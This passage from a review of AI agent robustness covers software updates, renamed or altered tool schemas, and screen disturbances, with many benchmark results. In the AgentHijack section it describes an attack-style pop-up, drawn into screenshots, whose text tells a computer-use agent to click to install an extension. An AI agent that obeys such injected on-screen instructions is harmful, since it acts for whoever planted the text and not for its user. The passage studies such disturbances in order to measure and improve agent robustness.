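In QGIS, Haiku needed fewer operations but explored as much as before, while DeepSeek explored less but needed slightly more operations. Yet both models gained about 30 points. In Writer, DeepSeek explored more and needed more operations, but still scored higher.

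The table covers only tasks that a model solved on all four releases. This makes sense because a failed attempt can stop anywhere, so its length means little. But it excludes the tasks that raised the scores, which are those a model failed on an older release and solved on a newer one. A release also changes hundreds of things at once, including bugs, so the two properties are a reasonable explanation of the gains, but the experiment doesn't isolate their effect.

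The third property, observability, means that an agent can read back what it has just changed. QGIS has a function that sets the angle of a fill pattern but none that returns it, so the agent has to search the pattern's layers for it. QGIS also had no function for reading back the appearance of corner markers in any of the four releases.

In 581 attempts, the agent reported that it had finished but the saved file failed the check. In 416 of them, the agent had read the result back independently and still missed the error, so poor observability doesn't seem to explain most of these failures. A separate experiment with ANIS, described below, gives better evidence about observability.

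### Why an update can still break an agent

The experiment supports the fairly narrow conclusion that several years of added functions can make a program easier for an agent that writes code and starts each task afresh. Updates could still break agents in other ways, most of which the experiment's design removes or avoids.

The biggest omission in Deskif-Bench is that the team did not train a model on one release and test it on the next, or give it scripts that had worked on the earlier release. Blender's developers called version 2.80 "an API breaking release" and warned that existing scripts and add-ons would need updating. The first two Blender releases in the experiment, 2.79 and 2.83, came before and after that change. Both models spent fewer turns exploring in the later one, but somebody who relied on 2.79 scripts would have had much more trouble with the same update. In TimeWarp, too,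 changes in design most clearly hurt models that had trained on a single design.

The team also kept only tasks whose result could be produced in all four releases. This is sensible in a study of interfaces, but it excludes cases like the export option that vanished from speedtest.net. It also excludes tasks that only the newest release can do. Programs probably gain more functions than they lose, so the overall advantage of newer software may be larger than the scores suggest.

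The choice of tasks could favour newer releases in another way. All 54 QGIS tasks are new, and if the tutorials behind them were written for recent versions, the tasks would suit recent functions. Operations in QGIS's growing toolbox directly support 22 of the tasks. This can't be the whole explanation, because 44 of the 48 Impress tasks came from older tests and Impress still showed a clear gain.

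Deskif-Bench also has no screens, and an agent that calls functions by name won't notice a moved button. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a test closer to a screen-based counterpart in *Augmenting Interface Usability Heuristics for Reliable Computer-Use Agents*. They built pairs of interfaces with the same functions and redesigned one of each pair to suit agents, with clearly visible states, stable layouts, explicit controls for each step and simple instructions. In one case, buttons for rotating and moving a picture replaced dragging. With all four changes, the small model Qwen3-VL's score rose from 13% to 59% and that of the agent system Agent-S3 from 21% to 61%.

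So screen design alone can have a very large effect on whether an agent succeeds. But Liu and colleagues designed the changes to help agents and chose tasks that depended on the changed parts. An ordinary redesign isn't made to help agents, and could just as well hide a labelled button behind an icon.

### Whether the models simply knew the newer releases better

A model might do better on recent software because more of its training data describes it. Haiku 4.5 can't have learned what was new in FreeCAD 1.1, because Anthropic gives July 2025 as the end of its training data and version 1.1 was released on 24 March 2026 (FreeCAD, 2026). But it could still have known version 1.0 better than 0.20, and most of that knowledge would presumably carry over to 1.1.

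Evidence from programming libraries points the other way. *LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on up to ten versions each of PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy, three Python libraries for machine learning and scientific computing. Scores were flat across versions for functions that stayed the same, but fell towards the most recent versions for functions that had changed, even when the model was told which version it was writing for. If desktop programs are similar, the Deskif-Bench agents should have done worse on the newest releases because they knew less about them. But the LibEvoBench models answered in one step from memory, whereas the Deskif-Bench agents could inspect the running program and correct themselves.

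That difference may explain why updates look harmless here. In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 11 older models descriptions of 270 real changes to Python libraries and asked for example code. Given only a short description of the change, the models at least partly adopted it 74.64% of the time, and 42.55% of that code ran. Some of the failing code used the old function even though the prompt described its replacement. With full documentation for the function, 66.36% ran. An agent in Deskif-Bench that made the same mistake would often see an error message and could try again.

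The experiment also does not include the largest recent change to QGIS. QGIS (2026) released version 4.0 on 6 March 2026, moving the program to a new version of its underlying toolkit while keeping outdated functions "where possible". The Deskif-Bench team says it used the newest releases available, but its last QGIS release is 3.44.9, even though its last FreeCAD release, a version of 1.1, came out after QGIS 4.0.

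### Giving the agent the manual

The appendices to *A Decade in a Day* test whether documentation helps agents use unfamiliar software. They cover four models on a larger set of 368 tasks, which adds LibreOffice Calc and GIMP. The agents had the official documentation on disk and instructions to consult it when unsure.

| Model | Without documentation | With documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 61.4% | 60.3% |
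| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 68.5% | 66.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 70.9% | 72.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.4% | 75.5% |

The differences are four to seven tasks, so they are best read as no change. But the documentation increased the share of tokens used for exploration. Haiku's share rose from 28.8% to 36.2%, and Kimi's rose from 24.1% to 32.5%.

Ashik and colleagues did find a large benefit, but they gave their models the page for exactly the function they needed. An agent with a whole manual has to detect that it lacks information, find the right page and pick out the relevant detail. After an update, a short note on what has changed may be more useful to a developer than the new manual, although neither study tests that on desktop agents.

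### ANIS: commands generated for the agent

The team's remedy, ANIS, builds a new interface on top of the program. A coding model lists what the installed program can do, using the program's registered operations, objects and menus, then writes and runs a command for each capability. ANIS keeps a command only if its effect remains after the file is saved and reopened. It then groups the commands by the objects they act on, such as map layers, and adds commands for reading values back where the program allows it.

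Later, ANIS looks for sequences of commands that recur in at least three requests. If a model judges that the commands in a sequence serve a common goal, ANIS combines them into a single command and tests it on a clean file. One such command creates a QGIS print layout with a map, legend, scale bar and title, which previously took five operations.

The next table compares ANIS with using the program's functions directly and with CLI-Anything, an earlier system that generates commands. All results are for the 368 tasks on each program's newest tested release.

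| Interface | DeepSeek | Haiku | Tokens per task, DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct programming access | 68.5% | 61.4% | 84,400 |
| CLI-Anything | 17.4% | 15.8% | 67,000 |
| ANIS, basic commands | 72.3% | 64.9% | 22,600 |
| ANIS, with goal-level commands | 74.5% | 67.4% | 21,200 |

Basic commands greatly reduced token use and modestly raised success. With them, DeepSeek solved 14 more tasks and Haiku solved 13 more. They also helped on Calc and GIMP, which the team had kept out of development. But on FreeCAD, DeepSeek's success rate fell from 96.8% to 77.4%, partly because ANIS did not produce some of the commands the tasks required. Many FreeCAD operations work only when other parts of a design already exist, and ANIS has trouble recreating those conditions when it tests a command.

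The extra gain from goal-level commands is weaker evidence because the team derived the commands from earlier solutions to the same tasks. When the team built the commands from one set of tasks and tested them on another, the commands raised the result from 64 to 67 out of 110.

When DeepSeek was told not to use the commands that inspect a file, its score with basic commands fell from 72.3% to 60.3%. The drop ranged from 30 points in Calc to zero in Impress, Inkscape and GIMP. In one Blender task, the agent had to turn a chair to face a table. Without reading the chair's starting position, it rotated the chair by 180 degrees, received a message that the command had succeeded, and left the chair facing the wrong way.

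ANIS tests its commands against the installed release, so an update could break some of them, just as Blender 2.80 broke old scripts. Generating a new set takes 17 to 36 hours per program. The team does not report testing commands generated for one release on the next, which would show how often a new set is needed.

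## Renamed and reconfigured tools: two tests of tool-calling agents

The agents in Deskif-Bench could explore a running program to find the names of its functions. Many other agents work only from a list of tools in their prompt, so changing an entry in that list can make them fail.

### What an agent sees of a tool

Each entry in the list is a tool schema. The schema of a weather tool might give the name get_weather, the description "returns the forecast for a city" and one required argument, city, which must be text. The agent uses the tool by writing a call such as get_weather(city="Leeds"), without seeing the code that fetches the forecast.

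A developer can change every part of a tool's schema without changing what the tool does. If get_weather becomes fetch_forecast, or city becomes location, calls in the old form fail. If the developer renames the argument but leaves the old name in an example in the description, the agent has to work out which name is current. The list of tools can also change while the first tool's schema stays the same. If someone adds a second weather tool with a similar description, the agent has to choose between the two.

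Real changes can be very small. According to Stripe's *Renames the parameter for custom settlement timing on the Balance Settings API* (2025), the company renamed delay_days, the argument a platform uses to set how long Stripe holds its funds, to delay_days_override to make clear that the value overrides a default. The setting did the same job as before, but anyone who moved to the new version had to change their code. The next month's change, described in Stripe's *Nests the Balance Settings request object under a new Payments parameter* (2025), moved the settings again, so an agent that had memorised the July form would have been out of date by the end of August.

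Notion, which makes software for notes and databases, made a bigger change in September 2025, when it let one database contain several data sources. According to Notion's upgrade guide, most calls that took a database_id now need a data_source_id. The two IDs identify different things, so an agent that passes the old ID under the new name will fail. It first has to look up the data source's ID, which it didn't need before.

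### How quickly tool lists go out of date

Tests of tool-calling agents had this problem early. ToolBench (2023) let agents call real web services, but frequent interface changes often made such tools unusable, according to *LiveMCPBench* (2025). StableToolBench (2024) made the test steadier by caching the services' responses, as *Toward User-Conditioned Evaluation of Personal LLM Agents under Temporal Interventions* (2026) notes. In a later version, fine-tuned models imitate the services. The trade-off is the same as with frozen copies of websites.

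Many developers now publish tools through programs called MCP servers, which use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard for listing and calling tools. The standard fixes the format of a schema, but developers can still change its contents. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) traced 515 servers through 9,273 versions, an average of 18 each. By the latest version, developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and withdrawn another 22.1%. The researchers also ran weekly tests of online servers for three months, during which the share that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0%.

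*Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026) reports less change. Over an 89-day period, 75.2% of the servers in the official MCP registry never changed their entry. But an entry contains only a short description of the server, not descriptions of its tools, so this count can miss changes to the tools. The registry also grew from 3,510 to 18,966 active servers in that time, so most entries had fewer than 89 days in which to change.

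### PIPE: the same actions under new names

In *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) used a method called PIPE to rename the actions in 16 existing text-based test environments, including an online shop, a database and a simulated household. (Trajectory-SFT is another term for trajectory fine-tuning.) In one variant the new names are synonyms, such as "press" for "click", and in the other they are meaningless symbols. PIPE keeps the tasks, the effects of the actions and the detailed descriptions, so an agent that reads the descriptions can still work out what each action does.

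If s₀ is an agent's score with the original names, s₁ its score with synonyms and s₂ its score with symbols, the score gap is

Δ = (s₁ + s₂)/2 − s₀

A negative gap means that the new names lowered the score. (Gu and colleagues also define the gap with the opposite sign, but their tables use this version.)

The table shows some of the results from AgentBench, which supplied six of the environments. The AgentLM models are Llama 2 models that another team fine-tuned on recordings from AgentBench, whereas the GPT models had no such training. The figures for WebShop, the online shop, are scores for how well the chosen product fits the request, rather than success rates.

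| Agent and task | Original names | Synonyms | Symbols | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentLM-14B, WebShop | 61.2 | 4.4 | 3.1 | −57.4 |
| AgentLM-70B, database | 42.0 | 2.0 | 13.3 | −34.4 |
| AgentLM-14B, database | 38.0 | 38.3 | 38.3 | +0.3 |
| GPT-3.5, WebShop | 46.0 | 56.4 | 50.5 | +7.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini, WebShop | 48.3 | 44.3 | 38.3 | −7.0 |
| GPT-5-mini, WebShop | 36.2 | 34.2 | 1.25 | −18.5 |

AgentLM-14B came first on WebShop with the original names and almost last with the new ones. The three GPT models were mostly stable. Of their 18 gaps on AgentBench, 17 lie between −12.5 and +11.3, and several are positive. The exception comes from GPT-5-mini on WebShop, where it coped with synonyms but almost always failed with symbols. On a second version of WebShop, from the AgentGym collection, its score fell from 21.9 to about 7 with either kind of new name. So a model can be sensitive to names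 even if it wasn't trained on recordings from the test.

Training doesn't always make an agent fragile. AgentLM-14B was unaffected on the database task, where the larger AgentLM-70B lost most of its score. Agent-FLAN, whose developers had tried to prevent dependence on particular formats, looks more robust in several environments, but it scored 0 on the household tasks and 2.5 on a knowledge task before any renaming, so those scores could hardly fall. On WebShop, its score fell from 46.1 to 13.6 with synonyms and to 0 with symbols.

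### Why equal scores can hide different learning

The AgentBench comparison is between old Llama models and newer GPT models, which differ in more than their training. For AgentGym, Gu and colleagues fine-tuned four open models and tested each before and after. The table shows Qwen3-8B's results in three environments, with the results for the two kinds of new name averaged.

| Environment | Original names, before → after training | New names, before → after training |
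|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 46.0 → 51.0 | 49.5 → 37.0 |
| SciWorld (science experiments) | 60.1 → 86.2 | 53.0 → 63.3 |
| WebShop | 10.8 → 86.4 | 13.9 → 82.6 |

On WebShop, nearly all of the improvement from training remained after the renaming, but on SciWorld less than half did. On ALFWorld, training raised the ordinary score by five points but lowered the score with new names by more than twelve points.

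An agent can pass the ordinary test by reading what the actions do and choosing the right one, or by reproducing phrases that usually came next in its training recordings. If the recordings and the test both use the words "go to", the two methods give the same score. The scores differ only when the words change. The same limitation applies to any test whose interface matches the one in the training data, including most of the tests of computer-use agents described so far.

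The recorded failures support this explanation. In one WebShop task the valid actions were "find" and "press", but the trained agent wrote "click". It wrote "click" again after the environment returned an error message with the instruction to use "press". In ALFWorld, another agent kept writing "go to" after a similar message with the instruction to use "navigate to". Untrained models hardly ever used the old names in such tasks.

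Old names don't explain every failure. In one case from the database environment, changing a name apparently disrupted a fine-tuned agent's whole routine. The agent had to find the number of medals won by the United States, but it never ran a query. It answered with the column heading "Total", then invented further questions from the user and its own replies to them.

### Interface Reliance

To measure how strongly an agent prefers the old names, Gu and colleagues offered it both at once. Each action appears in the list under its original name and a synonym, and both do exactly the same thing. For each task k, the researchers count how often the agent uses the original names (n_ori) and the synonyms (n_syn), and combine the counts over all K tasks:

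Interface Reliance = exp( (1/K) Σ log[ (n_ori + α) / (n_syn + α) ] )

This is the geometric mean of the tasks' ratios. The constant α, normally 1, prevents division by zero. Suppose an agent makes nine calls with original names and one with a synonym in the first task, and four of each in the second. The ratios are 10/2 = 5 and 5/5 = 1, so its Interface Reliance is √5, or about 2.2. A value of 1 means no overall preference. Models may favour whatever comes first in a list, so the researchers run everything twice, reversing the order the second time, and average the counts.

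On AgentBench's household tasks, the value was 0.96 for GPT-3.5, 9.91 for AgentLM-70B and 15.50 for the smaller AgentLM. The last value means that the smaller AgentLM used the original names almost exclusively. Fine-tuning raised Gemma3-4B's value on SciWorld from 0.88 to 7.69.

But on AgentBench's WebShop, where the AgentLM models' scores collapsed, the models had Interface Reliance values of 1.00 and 0.93. The measure records an agent's preference between two working names, so it doesn't show whether the agent could manage without one of them. The formula also gives 1 when an agent uses neither name, and α moves the value towards 1 when a task needs few calls. A value near 1 therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent will still work after a rename, and removing the old name is the safer test.

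Both measures can be useful during training. Gu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B for eight passes through a set of recordings and tested it after each pass. On the database task, early training raised the score with the original names but lowered the scores with new names and increased Interface Reliance. The scores with new names recovered later. The recovery was weaker in an operating-system environment, and on SciWorld scores were always lower with new names than with the original ones. A developer who stopped at the first good score with the original names could end up with a more fragile agent than one who trained for longer.

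Gu and colleagues suggest that agents rely on memorised names when they must learn many tools from few recordings, so developers should provide more examples of each tool. The number of tools can't fully explain this, because the worst collapse occurred on WebShop, which has only two actions. Training on several versions of an interface, as in TimeWarp, might also help, but PIPE doesn't test it.

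### Which changes to a tool list do the most damage

Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026), in *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*, looked at a wider range of changes and tried to repair the resulting errors without further training. "Interface drift" is their term for changes to a tool's presentation that leave its function alone. They tested three kinds:

- outdated or promotional text in the description, such as an example with an old argument name
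- renamed or reordered arguments
- distractors, which are extra tools with descriptions that overlap with the right tool's

The main model was Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model without special training on the tests. It had to write the correct tool call for 300 conversations from DICE-BENCH and 200 requests from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL). When the researchers renamed an argument, they also renamed it in the reference answer, so that a correct call using the new name wouldn't be marked wrong.

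On DICE-BENCH, changing the descriptions alone lowered accuracy by 1.3 percentage points, changing the arguments alone lowered it by 0.7, and adding a single distractor alone lowered it by 4.7. All three changes together lowered it by 5.0 points, hardly more than the distractor alone. These drops correspond to about four, two, fourteen and fifteen conversations, so the first two could easily be noise.

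This fits with PIPE, where renaming tools mostly did little harm to models that had not been trained on the old names. It also suggests that a growing list of tools is a bigger risk for developers than a reworded description. But each DICE-BENCH task originally came with only one tool, so adding a distractor introduced a choice where there had been none. That is a bigger change than adding a twenty-first tool to a list of twenty. On BFCL, the researchers added three distractors and the total damage was much greater, but they did not separate the effects of the three kinds of change.

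### Checking a call and repairing it

The repair method, SchemaShield-Lite, works between the model and the tool:

1. The model writes a call, and a program checks it against the current schema. The program looks at the tool's name, the required arguments and their structure. A valid call goes straight through.
2. If the model left out the name of the tool, it sees the list again and has to choose one.
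3. The model then receives the conversation, a short card with the tool's current schema, its own faulty call and a list of the errors.
4. It writes one new call, which has to use the chosen tool if the model's provider supports that restriction.

If the argument `city` has been renamed `location` and the model still writes `city`, the program reports that the required argument `location` is missing. The model can then pass "Leeds" as `location`.

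| Test | Before the changes | After the changes | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICE-BENCH | about 76% | 71.7% | 81.3% |
| BFCL | at most 80.5% | 58.0% | 80.5% |

The 76% figure comes from separate runs. The upper limit of 80.5% follows from the BFCL counts. After the changes, 116 calls were right and 84 were wrong, but 45 of the wrong ones had been right before. Even if all 116 had also been right before, the total before the changes would have been 161 out of 200.

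On DICE-BENCH, the repaired score is higher than the original because the method also corrects mistakes that the changes didn't cause. It recovered 19 of the 22 calls that the changes had broken and fixed ten others. On BFCL, it recovered 33 of 45 and fixed another twelve. It didn't break any call that had been correct.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues also had the model try again without the list of errors, to test whether a second attempt alone would help. Accuracy rose from 71.3% to only 72.7% on DICE-BENCH, compared with 81.3% for the full method, and from 59.0% to 61.0% on BFCL, compared with 79.5%. This is a weak control because the model ran at temperature 0, at which it gives nearly the same answer whenever it gets the same prompt. In a better control, they told the model that its call was invalid and listed the available tools. Accuracy then reached 75.3% on DICE-BENCH and 62.5% on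 BFCL, still well below the full method. Repair calls also had a higher length limit than first attempts, which may explain some of the remaining difference.

The method needed a repair for 16% of the DICE-BENCH calls and 32% of the BFCL calls, which increased the number of tokens by 33% and 47%, respectively. In a timed run on BFCL, a repair took 13 seconds and 27% of the calls needed one, so the average delay was about 3.5 seconds per call. That's acceptable for many jobs, but it would add almost three minutes to a run of fifty consecutive calls.

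Preventing mistakes may take less effort than repairing them. When the researchers put the card into the first prompt and made no repairs, accuracy after the changes was 81.0% on BFCL, as good as with the full method, and 77.0% on DICE-BENCH. However, they don't say whether the prompt had cards for all the listed tools or only for the right one, which would give away the answer.

Results on other models vary. Repair raised a larger Qwen model from 63.5% to 84.5% on BFCL, but Llama-4-Scout only from 63.5% to 66.5%, largely because Llama kept leaving out the tool's name. GPT-4o-mini lost just 2.5 points from the changes, and repair recovered most of them. Stronger models may therefore need the method less, though one older commercial model isn't much evidence.

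The changes are also artificial. To see how realistic they were, the researchers compared them with eleven entries in Stripe's and Notion's changelogs. Six entries matched, three were similar to adding a distractor, and two were larger reorganisations that the study doesn't cover.

### Calls that are accepted but wrong

Checking calls against the schema catches only those that violate it. After the changes, 22 of the 85 wrong calls on DICE-BENCH and 11 of the 84 on BFCL fit the schema and so were not repaired. Some of these may have been wrongly marked as failures. In tests on three other models, 11 of the 13 spoiled calls that stayed wrong after repair differed from the reference answer only in format or phrasing, such as "regular_season" instead of "regular season".

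A tool can also change while its schema stays the same. *Tool-Making and Self-Evolving LLM Agents in Low-Latency Systems* (2026) describes a working system in which a data source switched from percentages to decimals, so that 75 became 0.75. Every call still succeeded, and the developers learned of the change because a monitoring agent detected a shift in the logged values. In *Open, Reliable, and Collective*, Dang, Dao and Jiang (2026) distinguish such tool faults from an agent's misuse of a tool, and recommend that maintainers keep test cases for every tool and rerun them.

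Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Accepted but Wrong* for programs that need repair after an update to the software they run on. They wrote 73 tasks based on 60 documented changes in Python, Node.js and the database program SQLite. One change made Python's sum() more accurate, so new totals no longer match those already in a company's ledger. The program runs without errors under both versions of Python, and it may well give the same result on an ordinary list of amounts.

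In the main experiment, a repair meant choosing from a menu of code fragments, so the researchers could run every possible repair on the real software. They judged each one with hidden inputs, then counted how many of the wrong repairs would have passed the kind of check a developer might do before release.

A check with typical inputs let through 41.0% of the wrong repairs. Adding one input, written from the release notes to test the documented change, reduced this to 6.5%. These percentages depend on which wrong repairs are included. In a later stage, the team added wrong repairs that behave correctly on typical inputs, and 16.8% of those still passed with the extra input.

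The extra input also caught more of the wrong repairs that models chose. In 456 attempts by Qwen3-8B, 98 wrong repairs passed on the typical inputs and 24 passed the improved check. For GPT-5.6-luna, a low-cost commercial model, the numbers were 22 and 7. When models wrote whole programs instead of choosing fragments, the share of wrong programs that passed fell from 51.7% to 11.4% for gpt-oss-20b, but only from 71.3% to 48.1% for GPT-5.6-luna. The last result comes from only 23 wrong programs, but it suggests that a stronger model's rare mistakes may be harder to catch.

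A model can write the extra inputs. GPT-5.6-luna wrote up to three per task from the release notes and the requirements, without seeing the program, and only 7.0% of the wrong repairs passed with these inputs. Two smaller models did worse. The researchers also had GPT-5.6-luna mark the inputs for which the old output was no longer required, and left those out. This raised the share of wrong repairs that passed to 15.7%, because the model tended to mark the inputs that revealed the change.

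The expected results came from running the old program on the old software. If a tool's provider keeps old versions available, a developer could similarly send the same requests to the old and new versions and compare the results. But Chen and colleagues did not test web services or tool calls, so it is unknown whether one well-chosen request would catch as much there.

### Tests that add, merge and retire tools

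Renaming a tool is the simplest change. Chen and colleagues point to ToolDriftBench, a 2026 test that adds, renames and retires tools and measures how far agents' success rates fall. In *The World Won't Stay Still*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2026) generate successive versions of an environment from a graph of its data and tools, so that changing one part also updates everything that depends on it.

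Liu, Hu and colleagues built MCPEvol-Bench because old versions of real MCP servers often no longer ran. They had a language model rewrite the code of 123 servers, using eleven kinds of change they had seen in real servers, from reworded descriptions to merged tools. Performance on 201 tasks fell by 13.7% for GPT-5.4 and 14.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Added and modified tools caused most of the drop, while removing redundant tools made almost no difference. This agrees with the finding on distractors, and the models tested here were much stronger. But some of the changes altered what a tool does, so we can't attribute the whole drop to presentation.

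*Δτ-Bench* (Qiao, Pan and colleagues, October 2026) is a larger test with 1,588 tasks and six successive sets of tools. From one set to the next, some tools get new names or arguments, some split into several and some merge. Old tools may stay on the list or disappear, and some descriptions are deliberately out of date. Every task remains possible with each set.

GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's Codex software had the highest overall success rate, 42.3%. Without Codex, it reached 31.7%. These rates don't measure how much the changes lowered performance. The tasks would be hard even with a fixed list of tools, because the agent has to find the right ones among many that are similar and ask a simulated user for missing details. With Codex, the model was shown 90% of the tools it needed, but only about one in five of the tools it was shown was relevant.

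An agent can also pass without using a new tool that does in one call what used to take three, as long as the old tools still exist. Qiao and colleagues therefore compare each successful attempt with the shortest route they found. Among successful attempts with Codex, the shortest route was on average 64% as long as the agent's. The team also built STEWARD to keep saved procedures current. It records the tools each procedure depends on and revises only the procedures a change affects. In their experiments, this worked better than repeatedly rebuilding the whole collection.

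The test's checker also has a gap, because it doesn't penalise changes beyond the required ones. It compares the database before and after an attempt and passes the agent if all the required changes are there. An agent that used an unfamiliar new tool to make the right booking but accidentally cancelled another one would still pass.

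## Pop-ups, screen sizes and personal settings: small disturbances to a familiar interface

An agent can encounter an unexpected screen even when nobody has updated the software. A notification may cover a button, the user may have a smaller monitor, or a shopping app may fill its home page with the user's orders. Researchers measure the effect of such disturbances by comparing an agent's scores on the same tasks in the same applications, with and without them. To interpret the difference, they need to know how much the score varies between runs under identical conditions.

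### The same task ten times

An agent's results can vary a lot between attempts at the same task. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) reports repeated runs on OSWorld. Agent S3 with GPT-5 solved about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten attempts, but only about 36% all ten times, so on roughly four tasks in ten it succeeded on some attempts and failed on others.

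Models usually choose their words partly at random, but that explains only some of the variation between runs. The researchers removed this randomness from three small models and ran each task three times. The share of tasks solved all three times rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS-1.5, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for a Qwen model. All three models still solved some tasks on one run and failed them on another, perhaps because of small differences in how quickly windows opened.

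Unclear instructions contribute too. When a user asked for a "note" on a slide, Kimi K2.5 added a comment, but the checker tested for speaker notes. Another user asked to turn off "Dim screen when inactive". Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so but was wrongly marked as failing, because the checker tested a different setting, the time before the computer counts as idle. Some of the apparent unreliability therefore comes from the test. After the researchers rewrote the instructions to include what the checkers required, the share of tasks GPT-5 solved three times out of three rose from 45.4% to 57.6%.

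### How many runs a ten-point drop needs

Suppose an agent succeeds on 60% of attempts with an ordinary screen and 50% with pop-ups. If every attempt is an independent coin toss with those odds, and the agent makes n attempts in each condition, the standard error of the difference is

√((0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5)/n) = √(0.49/n)

With ten attempts in each condition, the standard error of the difference is 22 points, so a ten-point drop could easily be due to chance. By the usual convention, a difference needs to be about twice its standard error before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Detecting a ten-point drop therefore requires a standard error of about five points, which takes 0.49/0.05² = 196 attempts in each condition.

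These attempts can come from different tasks:

| Tasks in the test | Runs of each task, in each condition |
|---|---|
| 1 | 196 |
| 35 | 6 |
| 100 | 2 |
| 361 | 1 |

The table assumes more noise than most real tests have, because an agent solves some tasks almost always and others almost never, and those tasks add little noise. For GPT-5, the chance p of solving a task averaged 0.576 over all tasks, and p³, the chance of solving it three times in a row, averaged 0.454. The difference, 0.122, is the average of p(1 − p)(1 + p). Since 1 + p is at least 1, the average variance p(1 − p) is at most 0.122, half of what the coin-toss calculation assumes. With that much noise, a test with 35 tasks needs about three runs of each task instead of six.

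Researchers who want, say, an 80% chance of detecting a real ten-point drop need about twice as many runs. Extra runs can show whether the drop is real on these 35 tasks, but not whether it would appear on others.

### A new wallpaper

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues also tested very mild disturbances. They changed the desktop's wallpaper, cursor size, icons and time zone, and moved the dock from the left of the screen to the bottom or the right. Then they compared three runs on the standard desktop with a set of one standard run and two runs on altered desktops.

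The share of tasks Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved in all three runs fell from 61.2% to 55.7%, more than chance would easily explain. GPT-5's fall from 45.4% to 41.6% could be chance, and Kimi K2.5 stayed at about 36%. Claude's average success rate fell by 2.7 points. One of the three runs used the standard desktop, so this suggests a loss of about four points per run on an altered desktop. A new time zone can change the date, which may matter in tasks that involve "tomorrow" or "next month", although the researchers describe all the changes as cosmetic.

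### AgentHijack: nine disturbances on OSWorld

In *AgentHijack*, Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2026) applied nine stronger disturbances to each of OSWorld's 369 tasks, for a total of 3,321 disturbed tasks. They tested nine models, giving them only screenshots. Six were general-purpose, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and three were versions of UI-TARS, a model specialised in operating screens.

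The table gives success rates. The last column is for UI-TARS-1.5-7B with the researchers' remedy.

| Disturbance | What happens | Average of nine models | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | With remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 11.1% | 24.2% | 27.8% |
| Pop-up | A window asks the agent to click | 5.6% | 10.3% | 21.5% |
| Locked screen | The computer asks for a password | 5.9% | 10.5% | 20.2% |
| Resolution | The screenshot shrinks to half its width and height | 6.9% | 11.7% | 12.5% |
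| Extra application | Another program's window opens | 7.9% | 19.3% | 21.2% |
| Accidental click | Something presses a random button at step 3 | 8.0% | 22.5% | 24.4% |
| Minimised windows | All windows disappear at step 3 | 8.0% | 20.8% | 24.5% |
| No network | The internet connection is blocked | 8.8% | 22.0% | 23.1% |
| Marks | Fifty red stars cover parts of the screen | 9.2% | 23.3% | 27.3% |
| Subtitle | A line of text appears at the bottom | 9.6% | 22.8% | 26.5% |

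UI-TARS-1.5-7B was also in the reliability study, where it averaged 25.3% over three runs and solved 15.2% of the tasks in all three. By the reasoning above, the standard error of the difference between two single runs on OSWorld would be at most about 2.3 points for this model. Its losses from pop-ups, the locked screen and the lower resolution are 12 to 14 points, far more than chance would produce. The loss from the extra application is borderline, and chance alone could explain any one of the other five. But across all the models, 80 of the 81 disturbed scores are below the same model's undisturbed score and the other equals it, so most of the small losses are probably real.

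The three large losses are harder to interpret than they look. The pop-up exists only in the screenshot, where Sun and colleagues draw it using a method from earlier work on attacking agents. Its default text is an instruction to click at given coordinates to install an extension. A person could close a real pop-up, but a click on this one's "OK" button lands on whatever is underneath.

The resolution change also alters only the image, whereas changing a real monitor's resolution changes the mouse coordinates too. An agent that points to the right place in the smaller image could therefore click the wrong place on the full-size screen unless its software rescales the position. Mismatched coordinates may explain part of the loss, which would fit the remedy's gain of less than one point.

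The general-purpose models were given the password to the locked screen in their instructions, but the UI-TARS models were not. This made nearly every task impossible for UI-TARS. The 10.5% it still scored may come largely from the thirty OSWorld tasks that an agent passes by declaring them impossible. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the password, fell only from 8.1% to 7.8%.

### What the AgentHijack remedy adds

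As a remedy, Sun and colleagues trained UI-TARS-1.5-7B by reinforcement learning, running several attempts at the same task under different visual disturbances. They also added an "onlooker", a second copy of the trained model that compares the screenshots before and after each action and records what changed. This should help when a window vanishes for a reason unrelated to the agent's last click. The onlooker also checks for a locked screen or a missing connection before the agent starts, and requests a repair if it finds one.

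The remedy raised the average score under the nine disturbances from 18.1% to 22.3%. Most of that gain came from general improvement in the agent, since its undisturbed score also rose by 3.6 points. The average loss from a disturbance shrank only from 6.1 points to 5.5.

Pop-ups are the main exception, with a gain of 11 points. The gain of almost 10 points on the locked screen came from the agent continuing in a repaired environment. That is sensible in a product, but it doesn't show that the agent can deal with a login screen. The training also used 128 tasks from the same test, so some of the improvement may not carry over to other tasks.

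### RealGUINoise: disturbances in web pages and phone apps

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RealGUINoise*, built disturbances into the interface so that agents could interact with them. They saved copies of real websites and added code that produces a cookie banner, a delay or a misleading button while the agent works. For phones, they edited the source code of five open-source Android apps and compiled a disturbed version of each. *WAREX* (2025) adds network faults, delays and pop-ups through a proxy between the browser and the website, so researchers don't need to edit each page.

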